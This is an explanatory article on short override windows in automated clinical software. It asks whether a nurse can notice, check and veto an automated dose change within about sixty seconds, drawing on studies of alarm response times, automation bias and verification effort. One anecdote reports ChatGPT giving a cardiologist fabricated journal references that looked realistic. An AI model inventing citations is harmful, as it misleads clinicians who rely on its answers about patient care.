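# Short override windows in automated clinical decisions: can a person intervene in time?

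## What an override window is

In clinical software, an override window is the time between an automated system announcing an action on a patient and carrying it out, during which a person can stop or change the action. In an invented example, a patient in intensive care is receiving noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, through an infusion pump. At ten past three in the morning, the pump's software registers low pressure and displays a message on the bedside screen that the dose will go up by half in sixty seconds unless the nurse presses "hold". The nurse is at the next bed. The patient's real pressure is fine, but ten minutes earlier a colleague lowered the bed without lowering the pressure sensor on its pole, and a sensor that sits too high gives a reading that is too low.

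Whoever sets an override window has to decide whether, say, sixty seconds gives a nurse a real chance to stop a mistake. The clock starts when the message appears, which may be well before the nurse sees it, so the nurse nearly always has less time than the specification states.

The default action is what happens to the patient if nobody responds before the window closes. In the invented case, the default is to increase the dose. This is a veto arrangement, because the system acts unless a person objects in time. The same screen and the same sixty seconds could instead be used for a consent arrangement, in which the system acts only after a person approves. Requiring consent would have kept this patient on the right dose. But it would also leave a patient whose pressure really was collapsing without the extra drug until somebody came, which is why a designer might want a veto.

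The length of an override window and the default action when it ends are separate settings. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a manual page for agent software outside medicine, describes both. At the supervised settings, the software pauses for human input and applies a preset "timeout resolution" if none arrives within a "feedback timeout". A hospital that debates only whether the window should last sixty or ninety seconds may be overlooking the more important setting, which is what happens when nobody responds. Defaults change clinical behaviour substantially even without a time limit. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a study of platelet counts after blood transfusion. Clinicians ordered the count for 7% of patients before it became the default, 59.4% while it was the default, and 7.5% after the investigators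 switched the default back. The fall after the switch makes it hard to attribute the earlier rise to anything but the default.

An undo button differs from an override window because it is used after the system has acted. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) describes a prototype that recognises a medicine and logs that the user has taken it. One version logs nothing until the user confirms, another logs the event automatically and lets the user undo the entry, and a third logs it with no routine undo. Undoing works well for a log entry that nobody has yet relied on. A nurse can also turn a noradrenaline pump back down, but by then the patient's blood pressure has already risen.

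### The ten levels of automation

Veto and consent sit next to each other on a scale that comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten levels running from full human control to full automation. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the scale in the form that most later writers use. In paraphrase:

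| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a restricted time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
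| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Level 5 is a consent arrangement and level 6 is a veto arrangement. The line between them matters more than any other on the scale because from level 6 upwards, but not below, the system acts if a nurse does nothing.

Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has a single dimension, on which more automation has to mean less human control. He would measure the two separately and aim for a high degree of both. Override windows support his argument. Level 6 covers both a five-second window and a ten-minute one, and both a nurse with a large button beside the pump and one who has to log in at a desk down the corridor. Human control varies greatly across these cases even though the automation is the same, so a vendor who describes a product as "level 6" tells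 the buyer almost nothing about whether anyone could use the veto.

In another refinement, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. In the invented case, software does all four, and the window opens between choosing the action and executing it. But the error came from the sensor, in the first stage. A nurse who checks only the choice (low pressure, so more noradrenaline) will find nothing wrong with it.

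The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* use a shorter scale with a similar short-veto level, which they reject because it leaves no room for doubt or deliberation. They also reject the level below, at which a human approves the computer's choice of target, because operators come to trust the computer and stop looking for evidence against it. On that view, requiring consent does not solve the problem either. The comparison with medicine is limited, because a weapon that holds fire often leaves things as they were, whereas a pump that withholds its dose can leave a patient to deteriorate.

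### Two meanings of "override"

In the many medical studies of prescribing alerts, "override" has a different meaning. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which arrived with orders already ticked. Clinicians who did not want the orders clicked "do not order", then had to either defer the alert to the next visit or override it and choose a reason from a list that included "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". Clicking "accept" only moved the orders into a shopping cart, where the clinician could still sign them, leave them pending or cancel them.

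When a system shows a warning, overriding it means closing the warning. A tired doctor who clicks the warning away has overridden the system, and no drug reaches the patient. But when a system has a veto window, a tired nurse who ignores the window has let the system act.

A high override rate in an alert study can mean that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts, but in a veto window the same habit would produce a rate close to zero. A hospital could easily take that low rate as proof that the software is nearly always right. Dwell time, the time from an alert appearing on a screen to someone closing it, also needs careful interpretation, because an alert can stay open without anybody reading it. In a veto window, "override" means to stop or change the action before it happens, so "dismiss" is the safer word for closing an alert.

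An override can also be a mistake. If the patient's pressure really is falling and the nurse presses "hold", that is a wrong override, because it stops an automated action that was correct. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for human oversight that draws on psychology, law and computer science. Its most demanding standard for effective oversight requires people to intervene on erroneous outputs and leave sound ones alone, so that oversight lowers the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. A window that makes it easy to press "hold" in a panic would fail that standard even if nurses used it to stop every bad dose.

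### Complacency, bias and the cost of checking

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. A nurse who has watched the pump software make four hundred sound changes has good reason to check the next one a little less closely, but is complacent if those checks become too lax for the errors that remain. Investigators can measure complacency by deliberately inserting wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, and recording how often people catch them.

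Automation bias is giving automated advice too much weight, by following it when it is wrong or by failing to act when the system gives none. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* describes it as relying too heavily on a computer's observations and analyses over those of people. In its simplest form, negative consultation, a person has the right answer but switches to a wrong one after seeing wrong automated advice. For example, the nurse thinks the patient looks well, but reads the low number on the screen and lets the dose go up. This differs from complacency, in which the nurse never looks.

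Verification cost is the time and mental effort needed to find out whether a recommendation is right. For the noradrenaline dose, a nurse who thinks of the sensor needs only a short walk and a glance at its height, but otherwise the nurse could spend a long time searching the chart. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a study of AI-written clinical notes, uses the term "finite verification budget" because reviewing and correcting the machine's text is clinical work that takes time from someone's day.

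### Where medicine stands in late 2026

Hospital software mostly stays at level 5 or below. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before they take effect (BMJ Future Health, 2026), and products such as Oracle's Clinical AI Agent typically follow this pattern. Oracle's software listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions, follow-up appointments and referrals, which a physician then reviews and approves (Becker's Hospital Review, *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*). It draws on the patient's order history and the physician's ordering favourites. This probably makes the drafts more useful, but it may also make a wrong one harder to spot, since it will look like something the physician would have written.

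The same week, Epic, another large vendor of electronic records, released a tool that drafts notes and suggested orders, according to Awesome Capital's *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026). Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of a Colorado health system, described the prevailing rule in an interview with the trade publication Becker's: AI can recommend strongly and build the order in advance, "but a clinician must click 'accept'" (reposted in Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails*, 2026).

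Product news sometimes calls software "autonomous" even when it does not treat patients. HLTH (2026) uses the word for agents that Advocate Health has introduced in its inpatient pharmacies, but the pharmacy agent summarizes patients' records, and pharmacists use the summaries to verify medication orders. EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions* describes a more independent agent, MIRA, which retrieves patient histories and orders laboratory tests itself, though only inside a sandboxed record system. A pilot of autonomous prescription renewals in Utah has gone further.

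Medicine therefore has many systems that wait for consent, a few that act fully autonomously, and almost none at level 6. No hospital appears to have documented a deployed system that announces a treatment and carries it out unless a clinician vetoes it within a set time. One could be in use unreported, since hospitals seldom publish how they configure their software. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert*, a randomised trial of hepatitis C screening, describes the closest documented example, which has no timer. The test was added to the orders clinicians were already placing when they admitted a patient, and it went ahead unless the clinician clicked to opt out. Hospitals ordered and completed more tests this way than with an interruptive alert. This is a mild form of veto, because a clinician still started the whole batch of orders and an unnecessary blood test does far less harm than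 a wrong dose. Outside the hospital, a wearable defibrillator gives its wearer a short time to veto an electric shock.

There also seems to be no published trial of a sixty-second window in hospital software, so most of the evidence on whether the nurse could use that minute comes from settings that share only some of the window's features.

### What a real chance to intervene requires

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 that putting a clinician in the loop does not amount to meaningful oversight, and proposed four conditions for it. According to Duke Health's *Comment* on the article, the clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, gives the formal names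 as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. "Cognitive space" is a better name than "time" for the second condition, because a clinician can assess less in a minute when an alarm is sounding at the next bed.

A sixty-second timer gives the nurse some time to intervene, but time is only one condition. The nurse also has to know that the software depends on that sensor, be allowed to refuse the change without first ringing a doctor, and be able to reach a button that works. An organisation can meet some of these conditions and not others. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which used newborn discharge as its test case, found that recognising or escalating a concern did not necessarily give a person control over the final decision. Written guidance tends to be vague about time. Official documents on AI scribes, the tools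 that draft notes from a consultation, hold clinicians responsible for accurate notes, yet *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that few of them state how long a careful review should take. A veto window at least sets a specific time limit, so people can test whether it is right.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it, and they make intervention depend on both understanding and control. For a window this short a finer division is more useful:

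1. Noticing: the nurse becomes aware that a message is on the screen and that a clock is running.
2. Checking: the nurse gathers what is needed to tell whether the change is right, which raises the question of how long that takes and also whether a busy person does it at all.
3. Judging: the nurse decides, with the seconds counting down, whether to trust the software or the evidence against it.
4. Acting: the nurse presses "hold", and the pump registers it before the minute is up.

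All four steps draw on the same sixty seconds. If the nurse turns round after forty, the other three have to fit into twenty.

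## Whether someone notices in time

The nurse in the invented example turned round after forty seconds. Hospital studies give some idea of how fast that is, though they timed responses to other signals: bedside monitor alarms, laboratory results indicating immediate danger, pages and chat messages.

### Measured response times

Some of the best measurements of response time come from video. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital, with up to six small cameras in each patient's room. They timed responses to alarms that could signal a threat to life and sounded when no clinician was in the room. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, pointed cameras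 at the doors of ten infants' private rooms in a Dutch newborn intensive care unit.

Two other studies used computer records. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of critical laboratory results from one large Chinese hospital. *Electronic Health Record Messaging Patterns of Health Care Professionals in Inpatient Medicine* covers a year of secure chat about medical inpatients at four hospitals. In the table, "middle half" means the range left after excluding the fastest quarter and the slowest quarter.

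| Study | Signal | Sample | What counted as a response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonafide and colleagues, intensive care | Monitor alarm, no clinician in the room | 307 alarms | Nurse enters, or looks in through a door or window | Median 3.3 min; middle half 0.8 to 14.4 min |
| Bonafide and colleagues, general ward | The same | 878 alarms | The same | Median 9.8 min; middle half 3.2 to 22.4 min |
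| Joshi and colleagues | Critical monitor or ventilator alarm, nurse outside the room | Part of 5,451 filmed alarms | Nurse enters within 90 seconds | 26% answered; among those, median 55 s, middle half 37 to 70 s |
| He and colleagues | Critical laboratory result | 53,639 results | First acknowledgement on the computer | Median 35 s; middle half 20 to 96 s |
| *Electronic Health Record Messaging Patterns of Health Care Professionals in Inpatient Medicine* | Secure chat message | 14,329 staff | A reply | 75.9% within 5 min |

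For a sixty-second window, the share of responses that come within a minute matters more than the median response time. In the children's intensive care unit, the fastest quarter of nurses' responses took up to 48 seconds, so probably not many more than a quarter came within a minute. On the general ward, fewer than a quarter came within three minutes. In the Dutch unit, a nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. For the rest, a nurse came within 90 seconds about a quarter of the time, and within 55 seconds about an eighth of the time.

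These figures overstate the time to notice, because a nurse can hear an alarm at once and decide not to come. In the Dutch unit, critical alarms also went to handheld devices. In a questionnaire by Joshi and colleagues, nurses said they looked at the device immediately, but only 23% said they then went straight to the room. They often had good reason not to, since a typical low-oxygen alarm stopped by itself after ten seconds.

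The figure that applies to an override window depends on where the "hold" button is. If it is on the pump, the nurse has to walk there, so the arrival times are the right comparison. If the nurse can press it on a handheld device, the delay could shrink to a few seconds, but the nurse would then be deciding about a patient in another room. In the children's hospital that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, the text message to the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

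Response times also vary widely between hospitals. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) includes one intensive care unit where nurses responded to 93% of alarms, half of those within ten seconds, and a children's ward where 41% of crisis alarms had no response within a minute. A hospital that uses another hospital's response time could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

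The laboratory results look much more encouraging, with a median time to acknowledgement of 35 seconds. But a quarter of them took longer than 96 seconds, and in the intensive care unit the slowest quarter took longer than 139. An acknowledgement also shows only that somebody responded on the computer. He and colleagues did not measure when anyone treated the patient, and they included only records with complete timestamps, so a result that nobody ever acknowledged would not appear. The emergency department's median was close to the overall figure, at 37 seconds, but 9.5% of its results were still unacknowledged after fifteen minutes, the largest share in the hospital.

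Phones and pagers are slower. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* cites a Boston laboratory that took an average of 22 minutes to pass on a critical result, across 37,503 results. At the South African hospital it studied, clinicians acknowledged only two-thirds of critical results within a day. Those acknowledgements took from 80 to 198 minutes depending on the ward, and an automatic text message was no faster than a telephone call. *Push notifications for critical labs results* shows one week of pages from a laboratory to hospital teams. Most cases closed within ten minutes, but many took longer, often because, according to the technicians, they had called the wrong clinician or got no call back. An override window can close before a page reaches anyone caring for the patient.

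Hospitals built these channels for much longer deadlines. He and colleagues counted an acknowledgement within fifteen minutes as timely, and the Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* accept thirty minutes for reporting a critical result. A designer who sends a sixty-second veto message through the same channel needs it to work fifteen to thirty times faster.

### What lengthens the delay

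Bonafide led a second video study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, covering 100 children and 38 nurses on a medical unit, to find out why responses were slow. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the median response time was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6. So even a nurse with only one patient, when out of the room, typically took more than three times as long as a sixty-second window allows. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond even to alarms for lethal heart rhythms.

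Nurses also took longer to respond when the child's family was in the room (11.7 minutes versus 6.3). Nurses with at least a year's experience took longer than those with less (8.8 minutes versus 4.4). Responses slowed a little with each hour of a shift, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

The layout of the unit also matters. Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, staged 128 simulated heart-rhythm emergencies on six units in three hospitals. Staff responded faster where the central monitoring station was on the unit itself, and more slowly as nurses felt busier. Responses were also faster with an intermediary between the people watching the monitors and the nurses, although an extra link might be expected to slow the response. Some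 hospitals have no dedicated watcher. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes units where bedside nurses check the monitors intermittently while caring for patients.

One much more hopeful result from the Philadelphia study is that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, meaning that they correctly showed a problem that called for intervention or advice. The hospital takes these fast responses as a sign that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit* describes similar evidence from another study of a general paediatric unit. Nurses there decided not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the clinical context was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the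 room.

A nurse can often tell from the patient's condition which alarm to answer, but this skill is unreliable in an override window because the message before a wrong dose looks just like the message before a right one. A reassuring context may even mislead the nurse. In the invented case, the patient looks well, which is a sensible reason to ignore a low-pressure alarm and stay at the next bed. But if the patient is well, the extra noradrenaline is a mistake, and the patient will receive it unless the nurse intervenes.

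A nurse who is drawing up a drug or handling a breathing tube has to reach a safe stopping point before responding, which adds to the delay. In the Dutch survey, nurses reported that alarms interfered with their other duties. Just over half wanted alarms to go to a "buddy" nurse while they prepared medication or gave care, although they rarely told that colleague when they were about to start. Chat messages also compete for attention, with about 36 a day for each medical inpatient in the four-hospital study.

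The time needed to resume a task is harder to measure. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. The doctors described interruptions and lost time when an alert took effort to interpret, but the researchers did not measure how long they took to return to their work. Most of that delay would come after the window has closed, and it might affect a different patient. A hospital that counts only the sixty seconds will therefore underestimate the time each message takes.

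### False alarms and slower responses

Most hospital alarms need no action. In the first video study, 87.1% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care and 99.0% of those on the ward needed none. Nurses who learn this may respond more slowly, and the intensive care results are consistent with that. Bonafide and colleagues grouped alarms by how many nonactionable alarms there had been for the same patient in the previous two hours. The median response time was 1.6 minutes after fewer than 30 nonactionable alarms, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16.0 minutes after 80 or more.

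The pattern was less clear on the ward, where the median response time changed little (9.8, 11.6 and 8.3 minutes) but the slow responses became much slower. The time nurses took to answer three-quarters of alarms rose from about 18 minutes after fewer than 30 nonactionable alarms to nearly 58 minutes after 80 or more. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, either of which might explain part of the pattern.

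Later evidence weakens the simple account. The second Philadelphia study did adjust for other factors and found that nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. The 2016 review describes a study of adult surgical patients in which nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms, compared with 42 to 45 seconds for the others. But that study found no link between response time and false alarms in particular.

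This does not rule out false alarms as a cause of slow responses. A two-hour comparison can only detect a short-term effect, and a nurse who has worked for years on a ward where 99% of alarms need no intervention may be slow to respond from the start of a shift. A patient's earlier alarms also seem to affect how quickly nurses respond. In the second study, nurses took 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm for that patient had needed intervention and 10.7 minutes if none had.

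More accurate software makes this problem worse for an override window, because a larger share of its messages need no intervention. If the pump proposes 400 dose changes and one is wrong, 99.75% of its messages need no intervention, a higher share than on the children's ward. Engineers can try to remove false alarms, which are faults, but a message about a correct dose is part of how the system is meant to work, and the nurse still has to look up for it.

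Better signals can speed up responses. Researchers at Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center changed the alarms sent to nurses' mobile phones and report that nurses responded to emergencies 15% to 59% faster while receiving fewer alarms overall. Cutting the 3.3-minute median in the children's intensive care unit by 59% would still leave a typical response at about 81 seconds.

### Noticing comes before understanding

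Noticing an alert in time takes more than looking at the screen. The doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed described alert fatigue at several points. Sometimes they did not detect an alert, sometimes they skimmed it using mental shortcuts, and sometimes they read it but found it hard work to interpret. A log of who opened the message would reveal only the first of these problems.

An intensive care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, made a similar distinction by assessing responses directly. It counted a response as effective only if the nurse checked the type of alarm, interpreted the signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing the alarm without looking for the cause did not count. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before a training programme and 46.9% after. Some of the other alarms got no response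 at all, but if a nurse silenced an alarm, the nurse had noticed it.

Driving provides the best-measured comparison. A conditionally automated car drives itself in suitable conditions while the driver reads or writes emails, and it issues a "takeover request" when it cannot manage a situation. Researchers define takeover time as the interval from that request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, treats this interval as the minimum the car must allow, because a driver with less time may not complete the takeover safely and comfortably.

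A driver can have their hands on the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. Psychologists call this knowledge "situation awareness", and *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* uses a standard three-part definition: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver who has been reading email has to rebuild all three.

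*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compares earlier experiments on how much warning drivers need before taking over. Sanghavi and colleagues found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, but most safely and with the least strain with seven. Shi and colleagues found the best overall reactions at six seconds, and Tan and Zhang found the best situation awareness at 16 to 30 seconds. These results come from separate experiments, so they don't show how one driver recovers over time. Still, the warning that produced the best situation awareness was at least five times as long as the one that produced the fastest reactions.

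Events probably happen in the same order on a ward. A nurse can have a finger on "hold" well before knowing whether to press it, and someone who has been absorbed in another patient has to work out again what is going on, as the driver does. The finding about speed also means that a hospital should not take a fast press as proof of a good decision.

Takeover times from driving studies do not carry over to clinical overrides. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* notes that researchers have studied takeovers mainly in simulators. Even a distracted driver is already in the right seat with the road in view, while a nurse may be in another room. The height of a pressure sensor is also much easier to overlook than a lorry. However, pressing "hold" is simpler than steering out of danger.

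The two signals also mean different things. A takeover request means that the automation has reached its limit and somebody must act. An override message means only that the automation is about to proceed as normal, which it nearly always should, so the nurse has to notice a problem without being warned that there is one.

### At the screen or down the corridor

Suppose two clinicians get the same sixty-second message. One is a doctor who is reading the patient's blood pressure chart when it appears. If the doctor notices the message after three seconds, 57 seconds remain, and the doctor already knows much of the patient's situation. The other is a nurse who has to come from another room. A nurse who matches the median response time for answered alarms in the Dutch unit arrives after 55 seconds and has five seconds left, with the patient's situation still to take in. A nurse who matches the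 median in the Philadelphia intensive care unit arrives after 198 seconds, when the pump has been running at the higher dose for more than two minutes.

A doctor already at a screen can notice an alert much sooner than one who has to walk to a computer, though even the doctor at the screen might have a different patient's record open. Common measures can hide this difference. Dwell time on a prescribing alert, for example, leaves out the walk because the clinician is already at the computer. A short override window is more plausible for a wearable defibrillator than on a ward, because the wearer is always with the device.

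Staffing can turn the first case into the second without changing the software. If a unit gives each nurse two patients instead of one, or moves its monitoring station to another floor, the specification will still allow sixty seconds. The time of day may matter too. Bonafide and colleagues filmed their first study only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., so its response times don't directly show how quickly someone would respond at 3:10 a.m.

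## How long a check takes

Suppose the nurse in the invented example reaches the pump with twenty seconds left. The screen shows a mean blood pressure of 50 and a proposal to raise the noradrenaline by half. To check the proposal, the nurse has to find the data behind it, here one number from one sensor, and look for facts the software lacks, such as a change in the height of the bed. The nurse also has to assess the patient independently. Warm hands and clear speech suggest the pressure is adequate, and an ordinary arm cuff gives a second reading in perhaps half a minute. The nurse then has to compare that assessment with the proposal and account for any difference.

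Here the difference comes from the sensor's height. Every ten centimetres the sensor is too high lowers the blood pressure reading by about 7 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). If the colleague lowered the bed by thirty centimetres, a healthy mean pressure of 72 would show on the screen as about 50.

Reading the message more carefully would not reveal this. The software might add an explanation, such as "mean pressure 50, target 65", but the 50 comes from the same sensor as the proposal and is wrong in the same way. Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, had a similar problem with ChatGPT, according to Mint. He asked about implanting a defibrillator a few days after heart surgery, and the answer cited several journal reports that supposedly showed it was safe. The references looked realistic, but a colleague searched for them and found they were fabricated. OpenAI says its newer models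 are more accurate. Friedman now opens the references and reads at least the abstracts, which takes longer than reading the answer but actually checks it.

### Verification complexity

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, rated tasks by how complicated it is to check whether the automation is right, which can differ from how hard the task is to do. Finding a small fracture on an X-ray takes training and a careful search, but once software has circled it, a radiologist can look straight at the spot. If the software reports no fracture, the radiologist has to search the whole image again to confirm it. The total effort of a check is broader than this complexity, because it also includes reaching the evidence, such as the nurse's walk to the sensor.

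Lyell and Coiera searched the literature from 1983 to 2015 and found 40 studies, six of them in health care, in which people made errors while using automation whose output they could have verified. Most researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, believed that automation bias arose only when people did several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the automation's answer was complicated to verify. A hospital therefore can't assume that a nurse with one patient and no interruptions will catch a wrong recommendation. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because few of the studies tested statistically whether people did worse with the automation than without it.

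How a screen presents information can change how hard it is to verify. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people watched for dangerous readings. People did worse in the harder version, where they saw raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of measurement, than in the easier one, where the dials had their danger zones marked.

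### Checking prescriptions

Lyell and colleagues tested automation bias in prescribing with 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to treat nine invented patients. Each patient had a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient, and the student had to prescribe all the others. The system included a standard drug reference.

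For some patients, the system gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine. For others, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. For the rest, the alerts were switched off, and the students knew this. The investigators told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the reference.

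Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine for 49.1% of patients. They missed it for 8.3% when the alerts were correct and 77.8% when the alerts were wrong. They also withheld the safe medicine for 64.3% of patients when a false alert warned against it, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. Correct alerts reduced the total number of prescribing errors by 58.8%, and wrong alerts raised it by 86.6%.

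The alerts would still reduce errors overall if they were right for more than about 60% of patients, assuming that every error counts equally and that students behave the same way however often the alerts fail. These numbers therefore don't mean that a hospital should switch its alerts off. But some patients would still be worse off because the system was wrong, and an override window exists to protect them.

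Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, then analysed how the students had checked, leaving out the patients for whom the investigators had interrupted them. Students opened the drug reference at least once for 64.7% of patients, and 11 of the 120 students never opened it. When students opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it with no alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct alerts.

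Students who obeyed a false alert spent 23.6% of their time in the reference, compared with 29.7% for those who did not. For a patient with three medicines, the difference is about ten seconds. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think the reduced checking very likely caused errors. But the students chose how much to read, so the more careful ones may have read more and also made fewer mistakes for other reasons.

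Students often opened the right page and still made the error. When the alerts were wrong, 46% of students missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the page that identified the problem. Among students who opened the page contradicting a false alert, 45.9% still followed the alert. Psychologists call this "looking but not seeing", and an access log would record all these students as having checked.

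The students typically took 2 minutes 45 seconds for a patient with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a patient with eight, including the time to enter the prescriptions. They spent an average of 33.6% of that time in the reference for three medicines and 19.5% for eight. Multiplying these figures gives about 55 seconds and 63 seconds, which suggests that they read for about a minute in both cases. The estimate is rough because the percentages cover only the cases in which students opened the reference.

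Lyell and Coiera's review associated automation bias with cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes, and suggested reducing the load to limit the bias. In the experiment, however, students found the longer lists more demanding but were no more prone to automation bias with them. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of list were too similar in difficulty to show an effect, since without alerts students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in both.

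In a separate analysis of the same students, those who missed dangerous medicines had experienced less cognitive load than those who caught them. A plausible reason is that checking takes effort, so the task is easier for people who skip it. There was no such difference for students who obeyed false alerts. If a hospital asks nurses whether a veto screen feels easy to use, it may feel easiest to those who check least.

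Interruptions had no measurable effect either. But the students had plenty of time to resume, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. A nurse with twenty seconds left has much less time to recover from an interruption.

These times come from students working on simulated patients with no time limit, so they don't transfer directly to a ward. An experienced nurse may know from memory what a student has to look up, and checking a change to one drug is less work than checking a list of three. But the nurse also has other patients to look after, and the evidence may be spread across several screens.

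### Times for real decisions

Two experiments with qualified clinicians give a better idea of how long a decision takes when AI advice is on the screen. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), 23 clinicians decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A model called CORONET gave each patient a severity score from 0 to 3 and recommended admission for scores above 1. For the first five patients, clinicians saw only the recommendation and score. For the other five, they also saw an explanation, with one chart showing where the patient stood among earlier patients and another showing how much each of the patient's measurements had raised or lowered the score.

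*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation much closer to the invented case. Nineteen intensive care doctors examined a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. A large screen then showed a safe or unsafe dose recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctors confirmed or changed their doses.

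Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, told Mint that reviewing an AI-drafted X-ray report took him about 45 seconds, and that he could write one without AI in as little as 75. This is one radiologist's account, and nobody independently measured the times or tested how many wrong drafts he would catch. Because he compared his fastest unaided reports with his usual reviews, AI may typically reduce the time by more than 30 seconds.

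| Task | Who | What the time includes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe from a list of three medicines | 120 students | Reading the case, checking, entering orders | Median 2 min 45 s; middle half 1 min 42 s to 4 min 8 s |
| Prescribe from a list of eight medicines | The same students | The same | Median 5 min 25 s; middle half 3 min 59 s to 7 min 21 s |
| Admit or discharge, with the score alone | 23 clinicians | Deciding on one patient | Median 48 s when agreeing with the model, 61 s when disagreeing |
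| Admit or discharge, with an explanation | The same clinicians | The same | Median 38 s when agreeing, 84 s when disagreeing |
| Choose fluid and noradrenaline doses | 19 intensive care doctors | The whole simulated scenario, including the examination | Mean 5.4 min |
| Review an AI-drafted X-ray report | One radiologist's account | One report | About 45 s |

A veto matters when a clinician disagrees with the software. In Wysocki and colleagues' experiment, about half of those decisions took more than a minute when clinicians saw only the score, and well over half did when they also saw the explanation. The clinicians had everything they needed in one written summary. On a ward, where they might have to search a chart or walk to a bed, the same decision would probably take longer.

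Some of the shorter times reflect hurried work. Nine of the 23 clinicians finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes and spent less than six minutes deciding about all ten patients, an average of under 36 seconds per patient. A hospital that copied the fastest times into a specification would be assuming that those clinicians had checked properly.

Most of Abboud's evidence is in the image in front of him, but his review still takes 45 seconds of a 60-second window. A nurse who needed as long for a check would have to start less than 15 seconds after the message appeared to have any time left to press the button.

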